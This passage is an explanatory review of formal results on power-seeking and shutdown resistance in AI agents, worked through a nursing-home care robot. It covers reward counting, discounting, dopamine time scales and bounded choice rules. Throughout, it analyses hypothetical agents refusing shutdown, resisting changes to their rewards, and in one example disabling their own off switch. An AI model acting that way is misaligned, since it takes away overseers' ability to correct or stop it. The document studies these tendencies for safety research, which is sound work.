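- It is regular, so every region of possible utility functions has some probability, however small.
- It gives probability zero to utility functions that value all outcomes equally, since an agent with one of those would have no goals.

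These conditions are weaker than the usual assumption of independent random draws. The utilities of different outcomes may depend on each other, and they may cluster near 0, near 1 or anywhere else. If the care robot's four lasting states never tie, symmetry makes each equally likely to be the best, so the robot resists with probability 3/4 under every such distribution.

Tarsney uses "power" to mean the range of lotteries that an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a list of final outcomes with their probabilities. One option's range can be wider than another's in several ways, and some of these support stronger predictions than others.

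| What the more powerful option offers | How a random agent chooses between the two |
| --- | --- |
| Everything the other offers, and more | It is more likely to take the powerful option |
| Everything the other offers, with room to improve in every direction | It almost certainly takes the powerful option |
| A relabelled copy of everything the other offers, and more | It is at least as likely to take the powerful option |
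| A relabelled copy, with room to improve in every direction | It is more likely to take the powerful option |

Money and energy may come close to the second row, because they help with whatever the agent wants. Survival often fits the first row, because a surviving agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and it can do other things as well. The care robot in the original example fits only the third row, because it can't turn itself off after refusing, and reading has to stand in for being off in the relabelled copy. If the robot could refuse and then switch itself off later, it would fit the first row.

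Extra options do not always make a powerful choice more likely, which is why the third row has only "at least as likely". In a version of Tarsney's counterexample, the robot has two options. The first gives it reading with probability 1/2, tidying with 1/3 and waiting with 1/6. The second lets it choose between the same lottery with reading and tidying swapped, and a more extreme one with reading at 1/6, tidying at 2/3 and waiting at 1/6. A robot that prefers reading to tidying will always take the first option and one that prefers tidying will always take the second, so the chances are even. Adding the more extreme lottery doesn't change them, because only a robot that would already take the second option would choose it.

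Tarsney also shows that agents may take risks to gain power. If an option leaves room to improve in every direction, any agent with goals will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it. The size of the risk it will accept depends on its utilities.

### Options that power cannot rank

In many choices, each option opens up some possibilities and closes off others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. The proof uses two kinds of control, which the robot's four lasting states can illustrate. In one situation, the robot may veto one state, and each of the other three then has probability 1/3. In the other, it may nominate one state, which then has probability 1/2, while each of the others has 1/6.

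| | Veto one | Nominate one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A robot that is easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| A robot that is hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The entries are expected utilities. The robot that is easy to please prefers the veto, and the one that is hard to please prefers to nominate. Both kinds of utility function treat all four outcomes symmetrically, since we don't know which outcome is the odd one out. They are not regular, but regular distributions can come arbitrarily close to them. To predict an agent's choice without knowing which outcomes it likes, we therefore need to know how many it likes, and how much. Tarsney concludes that a definition of power that ignores where an agent's goals come from will either leave some options unranked or fail to predict behaviour.

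This matters less for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other prospect is better under any utility function, so an agent needs no particular goal to find absolute power attractive. Because expected utility changes smoothly with probabilities, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But Tarsney's exception may not hold if the agent's prospects are already very good or if pursuing absolute power would mean giving up too much. In a world where many agents check one another, even the most powerful cannot get near absolute power, and trying is dangerous. A nursing-home robot that refuses to switch off gains only three activities, which is far from absolute power.

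Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real machines are random, or even close to random. They might predictably include a dislike of power-seeking. If we knew nothing about an agent, a built-in dislike of power-seeking would be as likely as a built-in taste for it, and the two would cancel out, but they wouldn't for a robot designed to respect requests. But Tarsney notes that an even chance of power-seeking would be more than enough to worry about when the danger is a catastrophe. The same concern applies on a smaller scale in the nursing home, where one robot in five still resists if the odds of complying are 4 to 1.

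### Random desires without a drive to survive

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also begins with random desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow supposes that we expect the agent to like every possible world equally, that it is as likely to like a world more than we expect as to like it less by the same amount, and that how much it likes one world is independent of how much it likes another. A world can include the agent's choice, so the agent may care about what it does as well as the results.

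Gallow proves that such an agent, facing a single decision between two acts, is equally likely to prefer either, however many outcomes each act might have. This fits the earlier case in which the tendency to resist vanishes when the staff choose the robot's activity at random after a refusal.

This result is consistent with the earlier figure of 3/4. In the original case, the robot has four plans. It can comply, or it can refuse and then settle on one of three activities. Given any two plans, the robot is equally likely to prefer either one. But three of the four begin with a refusal, so refusal is the more likely first step. Gallow recognises this and derives from it one of three biases that remain when desires are random, a bias towards acts that lead to more choices later.

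Agents also lean towards acts that leave less to chance, at least when the value they place on each world is drawn from the same normal distribution. Suppose the robot can choose between being off, reading, and going wherever the staff send it, with three equally likely results. An average of three random values varies less than a single value, so going where the staff send it is less likely to be either the best or the worst option. The robot chooses it about 29% of the time and each of the other two about 35.5% of the time. This bias need not favor survival, since Gallow observes that keeping a new and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending it.

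The remaining bias favors an agent's present desires. Suppose a robot will choose between two prizes tomorrow, and altering its desires today would make it certain to choose the first. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever prize it now likes better. If it allows the change, it will get the first prize regardless of its present preference. When the values it now assigns to the three outcomes (either prize with its desires kept, or the first prize with them changed) are independent and follow the same distribution, it prefers to keep its desires two times out of three. A robot may therefore have a reason to resist shutdown if the staff want to switch it off to change its rewards.

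Gallow argues that a bias towards more choices is not a drive to survive. In one example, an agent can end the game safely or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent that commits to a whole plan at the start will probably play. Likewise, other people might threaten an agent, but they also give it decisions that it would not face in an empty world.

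On shutdown itself, Gallow's result is closer to that of Turner and colleagues than the tone of the two papers suggests, because a robot that refuses to shut down has at least one more choice to make than a robot that is off for good. They disagree mostly about what follows on a larger scale. Gallow grants that random desires make some choices more likely than others, but thinks they don't make the destruction of humanity by a superintelligent machine the default outcome. An act can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

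### Nine ways of being off

The count reversed once the robot had four docking bays in which it could be off. Thorstad's other objection exploits the same weakness on a larger scale. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that each stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

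If the care robot has nine interchangeable off states instead of one, 9 of its 12 lasting states are off states, and the share of assignments that favor complying rises from 1/4 to 3/4.

Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive answers. They can accept that agents would tend to enter Dreamland, but then the threat is easy to remove, because we need only give agents a Dreamland and tell them about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad finds the second answer more convincing but thinks it undermines the original argument, because if nine off states should count as one, it no longer means much that shutdown was a single state.

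The second answer is surely right about the robot in the table. If all nine off states have a reward of 0, reading is still better, with a reward of 1, so the robot still resists. The share of reward functions that favor complying has tripled, but this robot's behavior hasn't changed.

One can still count the things that the agent's reward function distinguishes, instead of states. If the nine off states must always have the same reward, they behave as one option with four possible ranks, and the share goes back to 1/4. The result then depends on how people write reward functions as well as on the shape of the environment.

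### Rewards built from features

Designers can't set the reward for each state in an environment with a trillion states, so they reward features they can observe or measure, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man or touchdowns in football. Most permutations of such a reward function would be absurd, because they would give a high reward to one position and a low reward to an almost identical one, with no rule to explain the difference.

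Turner later extended the theorems to rewards of this kind. In the simplest case, a state's reward is a weighted sum of its features:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

Here f₁(s) is the amount of the first feature in state s, and w₁ is how much the designer rewards it. We now swap weights between features instead of rewards between states. The proof still works if we can relabel the features so that every combination of feature amounts the agent can achieve by one action becomes a combination it can achieve by the other.

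Limiting the reward to a few features can make the tendency stronger or weaker. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go left to states marked with a triangle, or right to states marked with a circle or a star. If the reward depends only on shape, the count is one feature on the left to two on the right. For any set of weights, going right is then optimal for at least two thirds of the ways to assign them to the shapes, whereas the original theorem guaranteed only half. But if the only features are "alive" and "dead", the count is one to one, even in an environment where counting states would have given a thousand to one in favor of survival.

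Sometimes no relabelling of the features reverses an agent's preference. Suppose the features are the agent's coordinates on a grid. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). If both weights are −1, the agent should go left, and swapping the weights changes nothing because they are equal. For the argument to hold in general, whenever a plausible reward function favors the smaller set of options, its relabelled version must also be plausible, meaning that a designer might choose it.

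The result depends greatly on how much a reward function can distinguish. Turner describes an agent that watches four black or white pixels for 50 steps and can flip one at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the start, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect.

| What the agent's goal can depend on | Possibilities after surviving, for each one after dying |
| --- | --- |
| The whole sequence of images | About 3 × 10²⁹ |
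| Only the final state | 16 |
| The sequence of images and the agent's own actions | 1 |

In the last row, a dead agent has as many possible sequences of actions as a living one, so the two sets match and the tendency disappears. If a goal can take any form, we have no reason to expect the agent to favor survival. The tendency returns if the goal can depend only on results in the world. This matters for a robot whose designers might reward the act of obeying a request, regardless of the result.

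Turner has since called this line of work "practically irrelevant to alignment", though mathematically correct, because it treats a reward function as if it were the trained agent's goal. The work still helps answer the narrower question of which behavior is optimal under a given kind of reward function.

### Can one swap a person's mood?

Suppose the care robot's reward depends only on the residents' mood, which starts at 0. Reading raises it to 1, tidying to 0.5 and waiting in the corridor to 0.2, and it stays at 0 when the robot is off. Under average reward, the robot has the same preferences as before. But now the swap in the proof would have to exchange the reward for a mood of 1 with the reward for a mood of 0. The robot would then prefer leaving the residents' mood at 0 to raising it to 1.

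If every rule connecting mood to reward were allowed, 6 of the 24 rules would favor being off, as before. But a designer who wants a kind robot will choose the only one under which a better mood always brings a higher reward, and that rule favors resisting. This choice rules out the swapped partners that the proof needs.

So the theorem no longer applies, but the robot has as much reason to resist as before, because residents feel better when it reads to them than when it is off. If switching it off meant that a well-liked human carer took over and lifted the residents' mood by 1.2, the one remaining rule would favor complying. For a reward based on mood, we can therefore learn more by asking how people would feel with and without the robot than by counting reward functions.

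Swaps between people are easier to defend, because a designer could plausibly make the robot care more about Anna than about Ben, or the other way round. If the robot can read to only one of them, exchanging their names turns a reward function that favors one into a reward function that favors the other. We can use this symmetry to reason about how the robot will choose between residents, but not about shutdown. Neither resident feels any better when the robot is off, so exchanging their names doesn't change the off state.

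The proof isn't needed for the shutdown case if the robot can also stand idle without affecting anybody, because being idle then has the same effect on the residents' moods as being off. A robot that refuses shutdown can get everything that compliance offers and can also read to Anna or Ben, so under average reward refusing is never worse, whichever resident the designer favors. This is power in the sense of the first row of Tarsney's table.

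Moods that respond to the refusal itself are different. Suppose the robot's reward is a positively weighted sum of the residents' mood and the staff's approval, and that the staff now do hold a grudge. Their approval is 1 if the robot complies, even while it is off, and stays at 0 forever if it refuses. Complying then gives a mood of 0 and approval of 1, while refusing and reading gives a mood of 1 and approval of 0. Because these outcomes are mirror images, exchanging the two weights does what the proof requires. If the weights differ, one arrangement favors resisting and the other favors complying.

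If the staff's approval instead falls to −1 after a refusal, refusing and complying are no longer mirror images. With a weight of 3 on mood and 1 on approval, refusing is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and complying is worth 1, so the robot resists. With the weights swapped, it complies, by 3 to −2. With weights of 3 and 2, it complies in either order. No pair of positive weights makes it resist in both orders, so the majority of weightings now favor complying. The robot can still do the same activities as before, and only the staff's reaction has changed.

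## How far ahead the learner must look

The grudge in the last example changed the robot's choice because it never ended. Most thanks and scoldings end quickly, so they don't affect average reward, the criterion in Theorem 6.13. If the robot in the table maximised average reward, it would refuse to comply even if the staff offered it a one-time reward of 4 million. Whether the theorem's conclusion holds for a robot that works for praise depends on how heavily it discounts the future.

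### The care robot's threshold

If the robot complies, it gets 4 in the next step and nothing after that. If it refuses, it gets −6 in the next step and then 1 for reading in every later step. The reading is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore better when

−6 + γ/(1 − γ) > 4

which means that γ/(1 − γ) must exceed 10, and so γ must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. At γ = 0.9 the reading is worth 9 and the robot complies, by 4 to 3. At γ = 0.92 the reading is worth 11.5 and the robot refuses, by 5.5 to 4.

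Only the gap between the thanks and the scolding matters. If the gap is G and the best activity pays r per step, the robot refuses when γ is above G/(G + r). With r at 1, the threshold moves like this:

| Thanks | Scolding | Gap | The robot refuses when γ is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −6 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 40 | −60 | 100 | 0.990 |
| 400 | −600 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

For any γ below 1, a large enough gap makes the robot comply, but whatever the gap, the robot refuses once γ is close enough to 1. More enjoyable work also lowers the threshold. If reading gave a reward of 2 per step, the robot in the second row would refuse at any γ above 0.83. Unlike guilt that fades, guilt that never faded would count at every step, and so would count under average reward too.

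A low γ can represent a risk of breaking down rather than impatience. Suppose the robot does not discount future rewards but may break down permanently before each step of reading. The same sum applies, with the chance of surviving each step in place of γ, so the robot should comply if its chance of breaking down is more than 1 in 11 per step.

### What the theorems cover between 0 and 1

Proposition 6.9 is about how many reward functions favor refusing, so it can hold at every discount rate even though this robot complies at some of them. If we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, refusing is optimal with probability 0.675 at γ = 0.5, so most such robots would refuse even when discounting that steeply. The robot in the table is an exception because its social rewards are much larger than its other rewards. This is unlikely under a uniform draw, but a designer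 could easily arrange it.

Theorem 6.13 does not cover discount rates (γ) slightly below 1. Turner and colleagues showed that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. They left the matching question about optimal behavior to future work. Turner's 2022 doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, answered it for almost all reward functions.

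The answer uses Blackwell optimality, a stricter standard than average reward. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal at every discount rate sufficiently close to 1. Every reward function has such a policy, and that policy also maximises average reward. The two standards can disagree only when several long-run outcomes tie for the highest average reward, because Blackwell optimality then uses brief rewards to break the tie. An exact tie has probability zero if rewards are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

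Designers don't draw rewards at random, though, and a robot built for social rewards could easily have policies that tie. Suppose the care robot gets 4 for thanks, −6 for scolding and 0 for everything else. Thanks and scolding don't affect its average reward, which is 0 under every policy, so average reward gives no reason to choose one policy over another. Yet complying is better at every γ below 1, because it earns 4 rather than −6.

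The discount rate that counts as "sufficiently close to 1" also varies between problems. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor* (2023) defines a threshold above which solving the discounted problem also gives a Blackwell-optimal policy. The threshold is 10/11 for the original care robot and 0.999 in the last row of the table. Below the threshold, discounting can change what an agent achieves as well as how soon. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that if γ is too low, the favored policy may finish sooner but succeed less often. A robot makes the same kind of trade when it accepts thanks and gives up the reading.

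The choice between average and discounted reward is therefore a substantive assumption about the learner. Average reward is a reasonable model of a machine that runs indefinitely and earns most of its reward from steady activity, but a poor model of one whose largest rewards come from short social encounters, unless that machine is very farsighted.

### How long is a step?

To compare the threshold of γ = 0.91 with measurements from animals, we have to specify how long a step lasts. At this threshold, a reward loses half its value in about seven steps, which is about seven seconds if the thanks and the scolding each last a second, or seven minutes if they each last a minute. A γ of 0.91 per minute is the same as about 0.998 per second.

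Dividing time into finer steps does not change the robot's choice. If we divide each minute into 60 steps, spread every reward evenly over them and convert γ to match, the robot still refuses exactly when its discount rate per minute is above 10/11. But the choice can change if the thanks and scolding last longer. An hour-long scolding can deter a robot that a minute of scolding at the same intensity would not.

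### How people and animals discount

Discounting with a fixed γ is called exponential. In *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, Sutlief, Walters and colleagues review many experiments in which a hyperbolic curve fits the choices of people and animals better than an exponential one. On this curve, a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its full value, where k sets the steepness. The value drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

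Hyperbolic discounting can make preferences reverse as an event approaches. Suppose the care robot discounts this way with k = 1, and that the nursing home will scrap it after 20 steps of reading. Eight steps before the staff ask it to switch off, the reading is worth about 1.13 to the robot, and the gap of 10 between thanks and scolding is worth 10/9, or about 1.11, so it plans to refuse. When the request comes, the reading is worth about 2.6 and the gap is worth the full 10, so it complies. An exponential discounter would never switch, because eight steps of waiting would shrink both values by the same factor, γ⁸.

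Praise and blame thus restrain the hyperbolic robot only when the request is close. When the request is further off, the robot has a reason to commit itself to refusing, for instance by disabling its own off switch. If the reading never ended, the robot would refuse however large the gap was, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit.

Sutlief and colleagues show that an agent that maximises its average rate of reward can produce a hyperbolic discounting curve, so hyperbolic choices do not prove that an animal is shortsighted. Suppose an animal earns nothing in the 10 seconds between collecting one reward and making the next choice. A reward of 3 after a 20-second wait then brings in 3 every 30 seconds, the same rate as a reward of 1 with no wait. The wait cuts the reward's value to a third, as a hyperbolic curve with k = 1/10 per second would.

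Real animals do not always maximise their average reward. They are nearly optimal when deciding whether to accept a single offer, but when choosing between two, they often take a small early reward although a larger, later one would bring in more over time. Sutlief and colleagues suggest that this is because animals give too little weight to the time they spend outside the options on offer. Their model assumes that the agent keeps returning to the same choice, which a robot facing permanent shutdown cannot do. So even an animal that maximised its average reward while foraging might treat a single irreversible choice differently.

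### Time scales in dopamine neurons

Behavior reflects many processes at once. Recordings from dopamine neurons come closer to the training signal itself. Researchers widely think that these neurons signal the error in a standard learning rule called temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the learner's estimate of the value of its current state, r is the reward it receives, s′ is the next state, and α sets the speed of learning. The part in square brackets is the error. If things turn out better than expected, the error is positive and the estimate rises. The term γV(s′) passes value backwards from a reward to the states that lead to it. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that a circuit linking dopamine neurons to their targets performs this calculation, and that its wiring gives a γ below 1.

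Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, asked whether all dopamine neurons use the same discount factor, γ. They trained eight mice to associate four odors with water that arrived 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds later. They recorded 78 dopamine neurons, selected 50 for analysis and measured how much each neuron's response to an odor shrank as the delay grew. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odor with the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually. The discount rates averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

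In a second task, 13 mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. The discount rates inferred from 90 neurons averaged 0.42 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Masset and colleagues recorded 43 neurons in both tasks, and the estimates from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. This suggests that a neuron's time scale, or at least its rank among the others, depends partly on the neuron and not just on the task.

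Exponential discounting fitted single neurons better than hyperbolic discounting did. An earlier study had found the opposite, but Masset and colleagues think that study skewed its result by using unannounced rewards to represent zero delay. They suggest that the hyperbolic curve appears when the brain combines many exponential ones. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) had already presented a model of this. For example, if two exponential curves with γ at 0.9 and 0.3 are averaged, the first step of delay removes 40% of a reward's value, but the eleventh removes only 10% of what remains, because the steeper curve is almost zero by then.

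If the care robot had a single discount rate of 0.56 per second, it would need very little praise. If the thanks and scolding lasted a second, all the future reading would be worth about 1.3, compared with a gap of 10. The robot would refuse only if they lasted less than about a sixth of a second.

But a learner with a mixture of discount rates can behave very differently from one that uses their average. Suppose nine tenths of the robot's value estimates use a γ of 0.5 per second, one tenth use 0.99, and the robot acts on the mean estimate. The average γ is 0.55, close to the first figure for the mice. The reading is worth 1 at a γ of 0.5 and 99 at a γ of 0.99, so the mean estimate is 10.8 and the robot refuses. To predict its choice, we would have to know how much influence the estimates with the highest γ have.

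That influence is still unclear in real brains. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in three regions of the rat striatum, an area deep in the brain, work over different time horizons. Masset and colleagues leave open how the brain recruits neurons with different time scales to suit a task. The measured rates come from tasks that lasted seconds and may differ in slower ones. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) links the timescale of an animal's surroundings to dopamine ramps, the gradual changes in dopamine activity as a reward approaches.

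### Training horizon and planning horizon

A learner can plan further ahead than the range of its training signal. People order birthday cakes a week early, even though, if their dopamine neurons are similar to those of mice and discount rewards at a rate of 0.56 per second, a reward a week away would keep only a fraction of its value with more than 150,000 zeros after the decimal point.

The explanation may lie in what the learner values. On Byrnes's account, the steering system responds to thoughts, including thoughts about next month. Suppose the care robot has often received reward within a second or two of seeing a resident enjoy a story, so its predictors have learned to rate the idea of a resident enjoying a story as good. If it then considers reading a long novel to Anna over the coming month, the plan gets a good rating as soon as the robot thinks of it, because the plan includes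 that idea. The training signal is hardly discounted, even though the outcome is a month away. If the robot also understands that it can't finish the novel while it is off, it has a reason to refuse the staff's request.

Masset and colleagues also estimated each mouse's discounting from how it licked in anticipation of the water, and found no correlation with the discounting in its neurons. This is a small hint that behavior can differ from what neural discounting would predict, but it is weak evidence about long-term plans, since licking a few seconds early requires no plan.

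A learner can also be shortsighted for reasons unrelated to discounting. In a reply to a reader of *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner, writing online as TurnTrout (2019), distinguishes between being "farsighted" in the sense of having a high γ and in the sense of being able to plan many steps ahead. An agent could have a γ of 0.99 and still be unable to plan more than five steps ahead.

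With a γ of 0.99, the care robot has to foresee at least 11 steps of reading before refusing looks better than complying. If it foresees fewer and ignores everything beyond them, it complies, although refusing is optimal. However, a learned value estimate can replace the steps it does not foresee. If the robot has learned from experience that reading forever is worth 100, it only needs to look ahead to the first step of reading to value refusing at −6 + 0.99 × 100 = 93. TurnTrout similarly calls power a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. Such an agent can't check what its options will lead to, but it can learn that having options tends to bring more reward.

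The theorems treat γ as part of the agent's objective. They assume that the agent finds an optimal policy for its reward function at that γ, however far ahead it must look. With a brain-like learner, one could apply them to either of two objectives. The first is the objective that trains it, which combines the built-in reward function with the discount rate of the training signal. The second is the set of desires it has learned, with whatever weight they give to the future.

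These can give opposite answers about the same robot. A robot with a training discount rate of 0.56 per second is far below the threshold when judged only by its built-in rewards for thanks, scolding and reading. But if it has come to want Anna to hear the end of the novel, its own plans may put it far above it. Conversely, a robot trained with γ at 0.999 might pick up the habit of doing what the staff ask and never consider what it could do tomorrow if it refused.

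## Choice rules that fall short of optimality

The theorems described so far cover only optimal policies, which brains and trained machines rarely find. A robot that switches itself off out of habit, for example, is not following an optimal policy if refusing would bring it more reward. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues took a first step beyond optimal policies by measuring how much power an agent has when it knows only some of what it could do.

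### Power that depends on knowledge

POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for any reward function. By this definition, everyone who buys a lottery ticket had the power to win, because they could have picked the winning ticket, but that is an odd thing to say. The appendix replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. Suboptimal POWER is the average value of those known policies over a distribution of reward functions, counted from the next step and scaled much as in POWER.

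In the appendix's example, an agent stands at a fork with an enormous number of actions. Half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to end state A and half to end state B. On the right, one action leads to C, one leads to D, and all the rest lead to E. An agent that tries actions at random soon learns how to reach A, B and E, but it will almost never find C or D.

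If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and γ is 1, the agent's suboptimal POWER at the fork grows as it learns:

| What the agent knows | What it does | Suboptimal POWER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Acts at random | 1/2 |
| How to reach A, B and E | Goes to the best of the three | 3/4 |
| How to reach all five end states | Goes to the best of the five | 5/6 |

Knowledge also changes which way the agent should go. An agent that knows the whole environment has more power on the right, where the best of three end states is worth 3/4 on average, than on the left, where the best of two is worth 2/3. An agent that has never found C or D can reach only E on the right, which is worth 1/2 on average. It is better off going left, even though an ideal agent would have less power there.

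The same reasoning applies to the care robot. If it knows of only one thing it could do after refusing to switch off, refusing and complying each give it a suboptimal POWER of 1/2. Refusing has an advantage only when the robot knows of a second activity.

### When a change of reward redirects the choice

Suboptimal POWER measures what a bounded agent can achieve, not what it will choose. Turner and Tadepalli study choice directly, dropping the assumption of optimality and asking only whether changing the reward function would redirect the agent.

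Take any rule that gives the robot some probability of complying and some probability of refusing under each reward function R. The rule is retargetable from complying to refusing if there is a relabelling φ of the rewards with this property:

if P(comply | R) > P(refuse | R), then P(refuse | φR) > P(comply | φR)

Here φR is the reward function after relabelling. The earlier pairing argument then works as it did for optimal policies, so in every orbit at least as many reward functions favor refusing as favor complying. The proof doesn't require the robot to choose well, or even R to be a reward function. In one toy example from the paper, R is a number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise.

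The result is stronger if several relabellings work. Suppose that n of them each turn a reward function that favors complying into one that favors refusing, and that all the resulting reward functions are different. The theorem then implies that at least n times as many members of each orbit favor refusing as favor complying. Members that favor refusing or are tied therefore make up at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit, which is a half for one relabelling, two thirds for two and three quarters for three.

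Under average reward, the care robot's three activities contain three copies of the off state, so the bound is three quarters. Refusing is optimal for 18 of the 24 assignments, which is exactly three quarters. By proving the general bound, Turner and Tadepalli also proved a conjecture from the original paper that an action with 500 times as many options is optimal for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

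### Maximisers, satisficers and samplers

Many rules are retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli prove the n-fold result for any rule whose probabilities depend only on each option's expected utility, not on which option it is. To see which rules this includes, suppose the care robot ignores the brief thanks and scolding, picks one of its four lasting states (off, reading, tidying or waiting) and goes there. The table counts the outcomes across all 24 ways of assigning the rewards 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 to those states.

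| How the robot picks a state | Refusing more likely | Tie | Complying more likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The best | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| The worst | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Any state worth at least 0.4 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| The better of two random draws | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| At random | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The robot in the third row is a satisficer, which accepts anything good enough. When being off and one activity both pass the threshold, it is equally likely to pick either, which explains the ties. A quantilizer, which picks at random from some top fraction of the options, gives the same counts if that fraction is a half. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficing example also has ties for four of its six utility functions, and survival is more likely for the other two. So for some rules, "most" means only that shutdown is never the more likely outcome.

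Even if being off has the highest reward, the robot that draws twice complies only if being off turns up in at least one draw, which happens with probability 7/16. For this robot, choosing less carefully makes refusal more common. So not maximising doesn't by itself make a satisficer or a sampler safer.

These results assume that the robot can carry out what it chooses. Turner and Tadepalli contrast driving to a randomly chosen destination with turning the steering wheel at random. A robot that picks a lasting state at random refuses three times out of four, and one that picks between complying and refusing with equal odds refuses half the time. A robot that moves its limbs at random probably neither complies nor refuses.

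### A noisy care robot

Noisy choice is a common model of bounded behavior. Under the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann choice, the agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(value/T), where the temperature T sets the amount of noise. When T is close to 0, the agent nearly always takes the best option, and when T is very high, it chooses almost at random.

With the original rewards and γ at 0.95, complying is worth 4 and refusing is worth −6 + 19 = 13. The difference is 9, so

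P(refuse) = 1/(1 + exp(−9/T))

When refusing is optimal, the noisy robot refuses with probability 0.71 at a temperature of 10 and 0.95 at a temperature of 3. At γ = 0.9, complying is worth 4 and refusing 3, so an optimal robot complies, but the noisy robot refuses with probability 0.475 at a temperature of 10. Noise makes refusal less likely when refusing is optimal and more likely when complying is optimal.

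We can check that the softmax robot is retargetable by making the exchange from the original proof, which swaps the reward for thanks with the reward for scolding, and the reward for being off with the reward for reading. At γ = 0.9, complying is then worth 3 and refusing 8.5, and the probability of refusing rises from 0.475 to 0.63. This modest change in behavior qualifies as a full reversal under the theorem, because the theorem's condition depends only on which choice is more likely.

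So far the robot has compared two actions. Turner and Tadepalli instead apply softmax to whole outcomes, so refusal counts three times, once for each activity. At γ = 0.95 and a temperature of 10, this raises the probability of refusing from 0.71 to 0.80. As the temperature rises further, that probability approaches 3/4 instead of 1/2.

### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli's main case study is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. It is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. The player starts in a room with one key, and the swords, torches and amulets are all in other rooms.

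Two retargetable agents can have opposite tendencies if one chooses by immediate reward and the other by where it ends up, as the player's first move shows. The player has five possible moves, one of which is down. At least four times as many reward functions give the highest immediate reward to one of the other moves as give it to down. If every move except down is fatal, an agent that takes the move with the highest immediate reward will usually die, while an agent that chooses by where it ends up will usually go down and live.

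The agent receives a reward at the end of the episode for the items it holds. Staying in the first room can yield only the key. Leaving lets it finish with a sword, a torch or an amulet instead, which gives three copies of the key option. If each item has a positive value and the agent maximises its reward, it therefore tends to leave the room for at least three quarters of the possible value assignments.

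Real learning algorithms must discover these options first. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never got the first key in an earlier experiment that Turner and Tadepalli cite. Since it never received a reward for any item, changing the items' values could not have made it leave the room. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms is retargetable, because if it stays for the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword will make it leave for the sword. Go-Explore, which was built to explore thoroughly and remember how to return to what it found, is probably even more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli argue for this but did not test it by retraining the algorithms on swapped rewards.

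In "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" (2022), Turner and Tadepalli infer that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, so power-seeking will grow with ability. This counts against the hope that bounded agents are safe because they fall short of optimality. They argue that the agents of 2022 posed little danger of this kind because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers, and that better training would remove this protection.

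Thorstad counts this work among the results built on the original model and expects many of the same objections to apply. The objection to equal weights clearly does, because we can infer from retargetability that a different reward function would have redirected the robot, but not how likely its designers were to choose one. However, the objection that real agents are not optimal does not apply to the new theorem.

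### Making the most of limited capacity

Softmax treats all errors alike, but people's errors have a pattern. Research on resource-rational choice asks what the best policy would be for an agent with limited memory and attention. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, limit how much information about the present state can influence the choice of action. The best policy under that limit is

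P(action | state) ∝ exp[β × value + log P(action)]

where β is 1/T and P(action) is how often the agent takes the action across all states. Without the last term this would be ordinary softmax. With it, an agent that can't attend closely to its situation leans towards whatever it usually does.

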